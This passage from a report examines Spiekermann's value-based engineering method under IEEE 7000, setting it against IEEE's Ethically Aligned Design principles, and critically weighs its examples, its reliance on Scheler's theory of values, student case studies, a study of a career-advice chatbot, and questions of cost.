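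Spiekermann called the values on these lists "hygiene factors" and thought that digital technology would improve greatly if every IT system respected them, but she considered them only a minimum. She argued that lists leave out values that matter in a particular setting and, with less evidence, that they steer a design team's attention towards the values they name.

### Values that the lists leave out

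Her main example is a pair of voice assistants. In 2017, when a user in the United States said they were sad, Amazon's Alexa replied "I wish I had arms to cuddle you". The assistant from the Russian company Yandex replied "No one said life is a fun event". Alexa's answer conveys closeness and compassion, while Yandex's conveys mental toughness. Spiekermann thought that widely used assistants could influence people's attitude to life, especially that of children who grow up with them. She had no data on such effects, but the developers had to choose an answer, and the common lists of principles do not mention the values involved. A team could make either assistant private, secure and transparent without discussing how it should respond to a sad child.

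Spiekermann did not mention EAD in the paper, so the comparison with EAD is this report's. She did cite IBM's *Everyday Ethics for AI* as an example of a company's principles, and IEEE had named that guide as one of the industry resources EAD was influencing. The First Edition of EAD has its own list of values, the eight General Principles.

| General Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Human rights | Systems respect, promote and protect internationally recognised rights |
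| Well-being | Developers treat greater human well-being as a main measure of success |
| Data agency | People can access their data, share it securely and control their identity |
| Effectiveness | Developers and operators show that a system works and suits its purpose |
| Transparency | People can always find out the basis of a decision |
| Accountability | There is a clear rationale for every decision |
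| Awareness of misuse | Developers guard against misuse and risks |
| Competence | Developers specify the skills needed for safe operation, and operators have them |

Most of these principles concern how people build, explain and run a system, whatever its purpose, so they apply equally to both voice assistants. Only well-being bears directly on the choice between the two answers, but it doesn't settle that choice. Developers could defend the comforting answer because it makes the user feel better now, or the blunt one because it prepares the user for hardship. EAD therefore covers more than the five common values do, but a team would still have to work out what well-being means for its users.

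IEEE expected people to adapt EAD to particular sectors, and conceded that coding human rights directly into a system might be impossible because their application depends on context. But EAD's readers still start from its principles, whereas Spiekermann wanted teams to start from the people a product would affect.

### The shop exercise

Spiekermann based her claim that lists steer attention on an exercise with innovation management students in Vienna. The students considered an app that would help older customers in a fashion shop by tracking their location. One group, which had read a list of values that included privacy, named privacy as the most important ethical challenge. The other group had no list but visited the shop and talked to older customers. It concluded that the most important value the app could offer was "Help", and that privacy became secondary for these customers once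 they got help in return for their location data.

Spiekermann attributed the difference to the list. But only one group had visited the shop, which could also explain the difference. To isolate the effect of the list, she would have had to send both groups there or neither. She also gave no group sizes. The two answers may not conflict, because someone can believe both that privacy is the app's greatest ethical challenge and that the help it provides is its greatest benefit. The exercise supports talking to stakeholders more strongly than it supports avoiding lists.

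In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) make a specialist called the Value Lead responsible for keeping existing lists of principles out of the first search for values. Value Leads must still know the widely accepted principles in detail, because the team will need them later.

### From a value to a system requirement

The shopping app also shows how the method works. Spiekermann did not publish every step of the students' analysis, so some details below are illustrative.

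The team first describes how the app will work and whom it will affect, including sales staff and shoppers who do not use it. Team members and stakeholder representatives then consider three questions, each taken from a moral theory.

- **Utilitarianism:** Which values would the app affect, for better or worse? Customers might save time but lose privacy.
- **Virtue ethics:** How would it change people's character in the long term? Staff might stop noticing who needs help unless their phones alert them.
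- **Duty ethics:** Which personal principles do team members see affected that they want to preserve in society? One of them might believe that nobody should have to accept tracking to get good service.

Spiekermann wanted the choice of stakeholders and their discussion to meet standards that few companies are likely to achieve. These standards come from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought a norm was valid only if everyone affected could accept it in free and open debate.

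The team sorts the answers into core values, which people want for their own sake, and value qualities, which are the more concrete forms a core value takes in this setting. The qualities of Help include reaching sales staff quickly, finding one's way around the shop more easily and saving time, while those of privacy include informed consent and security. Stakeholders rarely think of every quality, so the team looks for missing ones in the law and in philosophical writing. European data protection law, for example, would add a limit on how long the shop may keep location records.

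Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. They consider whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and avoids unnecessary harm, and whether the organisation is using people merely as a means. They should also preserve the environment as far as possible, respect any ethical principles the organisation has published, and take account of existing ethical guidelines. The organisation's leaders must be able to take personal responsibility for the ranking and commit to it in the company's mission.

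At this stage the team uses value lists again, and these could include EAD's eight principles. It also compares its ranking with the law and with human rights agreements. In 2021, Spiekermann wrote that if stakeholders had ranked help above privacy, privacy would move back to first place after this comparison. A year later, Spiekermann and Winkler wrote only that privacy might come first, or would at least rank high enough for the system to comply with the law. The later version is easier to defend, because a legal duty to protect privacy does not imply that privacy matters more than help.

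In the 2021 version, the team ends up with the same top priority as the students who had read the list. Visiting the shop still gives the team a second value to design for and a better idea of why customers might want the app.

If the company decides to go ahead, the team writes ethical value requirements for each quality. It then asks what could prevent the company from meeting them and turns the answers into system requirements.

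| | Help | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Value quality | Quick access to sales staff | Informed consent |
| Ethical value requirement | The shop employs enough staff to answer calls for help | Customers can consent easily, using information a layperson understands |
| Threat | Nobody notices a call | Customers agree without reading a long notice |
| System requirement | A large help button; unanswered calls go to a second employee | A short notice; tracking stays off until the customer agrees |

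The help button, its staffing and the consent requirement are Spiekermann and Winkler's own examples. Managers are responsible for the staffing, without which the button is useless. In 2021 Spiekermann thought a rigorous threat analysis was excessive for values such as compassion, and wanted teams to discuss prototypes with stakeholders instead. By 2022 she and Winkler recommended a simpler threat analysis for most systems, and a more detailed one where values such as health or security were at stake.

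The team may also find that the harms outweigh the benefits, in which case Spiekermann thought the company should not build the system.

The method therefore keeps value lists as a check on the values the team has found. Leading figures in the initiative saw the method as a continuation of their work on principles. In an endorsement printed in Spiekermann's 2023 handbook on the method, Chatila, her former co-chair, praised the book for "bridging the gap between theory and practice". Karachalios described a journey from high-level principles to practical guidance. People write endorsements to promote a book, but neither man presented her method as a rejection of EAD.

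### Scheler's theory of values

Spiekermann expected readers to ask what help in a clothes shop has to do with ethics, and she drew her answer from the German philosopher Max Scheler. Scheler thought that things, people and activities can carry values, which people recognise through feeling. A help button gives the app the potential to be helpful, and the customer experiences that value when an assistant arrives quickly. On this view, ethics is about the good a product can do as well as the harm it should avoid.

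She needs such a theory because her interviews with shoppers would otherwise be hard to distinguish from market research. *The Power of Ethics* (Bednar and Spiekermann, 2023) cited a similar criticism of value sensitive design, that without an ethical framework the values found this way are only individual preferences. Spiekermann sees core values as more than preferences and compared them to Plato's eternal ideas.

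Scheler's theory holds that values exist independently of the people who hold them, which many philosophers deny. The theory is also of limited help when people disagree. Some developers will feel that compassion is the higher value for a voice assistant and others that toughness is, and engineers have no test that both sides would accept. The theory also does not fit easily with the rest of the method, which takes its question about duty and some of its ranking criteria from Immanuel Kant, whose ethics Scheler set out to criticise.

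These problems matter less in practice than in theory. A company can interview shoppers, ask the three questions and write requirements without believing in eternal values. Spiekermann did not think feelings were enough, so her method also uses moral theories and the law.

### What the studies found

In three case studies that Spiekermann reported in 2021, stakeholders each named 16 to 19 values on average. In one of the studies, innovation management students examined a platform from a Viennese telemedicine start-up. They found 54 ways it might violate values and 63 positive values it could promote, which the researchers grouped into 13 core values. These numbers are much larger than EAD's eight principles, but they do not show how many of the values were important, or how many an experienced team would have placed under a broad principle such as well-being.

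Bednar and Spiekermann later published the research in more detail. The participants were 71 master's students in information systems. Twelve worked on an app for bicycle couriers, 24 on a smart teddy bear, and 35, in 18 teams, on the telemedicine platform. The students first drew up a product roadmap, a plan of features based on technology, competition and what users were likely to need. After six hours of teaching on the three moral theories, they analysed the same product again using the ethical questions. The researchers counted only ideas from the second task that a participant had not already had in the first.

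| Average per participant or team | Product roadmap | Ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas about values | 5.4 | 17.8 |
| Possible harmful effects | 0 | 10.0 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Types of value covered | 2.1 | 4.3 |

In the second task, the average number of ideas about values ranged from 16.1 to 19.4 across the three products. The earlier figure of 16 to 19 probably came from this range. If so, the "stakeholders" were students, and for the telemedicine platform, ideas were counted per team, usually of two people.

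Part of the large differences in the table may come from the study's design. All the students did the roadmap first, so they knew the product better by the second task. Only the ethical questions asked directly about harms, so it is unsurprising that the students listed none in the roadmap. The result was ten against zero, which cannot be expressed as a multiple, although Spiekermann and Winkler described it as "10 times more value harm detection".

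The study also provides little evidence about value lists, because Bednar and Spiekermann compared their questions with a roadmap. Testing Spiekermann's argument would require a group that worked from a list such as the General Principles and had the same time and training as the other groups.

Using several moral theories has more support. The utilitarian question produced the most ideas, but the question about character uncovered 44 of the 47 virtues the students identified. It led them to consider, for instance, whether patients who can always reach a doctor online would become impatient. The same two researchers had already argued for using the theories together in a 2022 article.

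One finding supports the use of lists. Only 1.1% of the ideas from the ethical questions concerned the environment, and the roadmaps produced none. Bednar and Spiekermann called this "a meagre result" and did not know whether their instructions or the theories had caused it. A list might have reminded the students of the environment, since the chapter on EAD's General Principles puts benefits to the natural environment beside benefits to humanity. The ranking criteria in IEEE 7000 also mention the environment, but a team reaches them only after its search for values. Bednar and Spiekermann also offered the study's 187 values and virtues, in effect a very long list, as inspiration for future projects.

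Spiekermann and three colleagues again argued against general guidelines in *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, their study of the career-advice chatbot, which a European employment service had based on ChatGPT. From 16,908 conversations, they selected 187 that were ethically sensitive, such as those in which users mentioned an illness or money problems. These contained 593 chatbot replies. The researchers identified nine values and 32 ways in which the replies fell short of them. The most common problems concerned attentiveness. For example, the chatbot recommended teaching to someone who had said they no longer wanted to teach. It technically avoided discrimination by offering users a range of careers, but its recommendations reinforced gender stereotypes.

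This supports Spiekermann's claim that a system can comply with a principle and still treat people badly. But the study shows only that a well-known list covered the subject in too little detail. The researchers wrote that their nine values align with the common aim of making language models helpful, honest and harmless, and add detail to it. They did not compare their approach with an analysis based on that list. They also inferred the values from the conversations, without interviewing the users.

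### Cost, reluctant managers and measurement

Spiekermann acknowledged that her own method takes more time, money and cooperation than ordinary development, and that investors may not want to pay for benefits they cannot see on a balance sheet. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform that tried the method, told her in an interview that it would change 80–85% of how one designs a system and that he would "definitely use it again". She and Winkler argued that the method produces more product ideas, but they did not measure whether these ideas earned back the cost.

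The telemedicine start-up's chief executive was less enthusiastic and did not welcome a long account of the harm his platform might do, let alone the expense of preventing it. Spiekermann's answer was that companies should start looking for such harm before they settle on a business model. This is sensible advice for a new product but less useful to a company with an existing product, which would have to be willing to rethink its business.

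Companies also depend on partners they do not control. In *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) named responsibility in networks of connected services as a challenge for the method. Two years later, they advised companies to involve their main suppliers in the analysis. If a supplier would not allow access to its systems, the company should drop it or build the component itself. An employment service that bases its career adviser on ChatGPT has little power to make such demands of OpenAI and could not easily build a replacement.

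Spiekermann also accepted that nobody can measure ethical success precisely. A company cannot count the harms it avoided, and one can only assume that even Wikipedia promotes knowledge. She thought managers should still pursue such values, and she and Winkler recommended adding testable thresholds to ethical value requirements where possible. For instance, a shop could test whether customers understand its consent notice, even though it could not measure how much privacy they have.

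Others want such thresholds to have more force. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) describes the IEEE 7000 series as centred on developers and only partly covering how companies deploy and monitor systems. Spiekermann's method partly addresses this, because a team can add unexpected effects to its value register after release. The method has no similar answer to Catapang's other criticism, that voluntary frameworks may be too weak to deal with large-scale risks. The 2019 interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues suggest this is a real problem, since none of the five companies used any tool or method for AI ethics.

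Catapang agreed with Spiekermann that a fixed set of values makes a framework less adaptable, and proposed a series of automatic checks during development and use. One of them could stop a release if, say, a customer service chatbot recommended refunds much more often to one group than to another. Someone would still have to decide whether equal refund rates were the right thing to check, which is the kind of question Spiekermann's process is meant to answer. Catapang published a plan for evaluating the checks but had not yet tested them.
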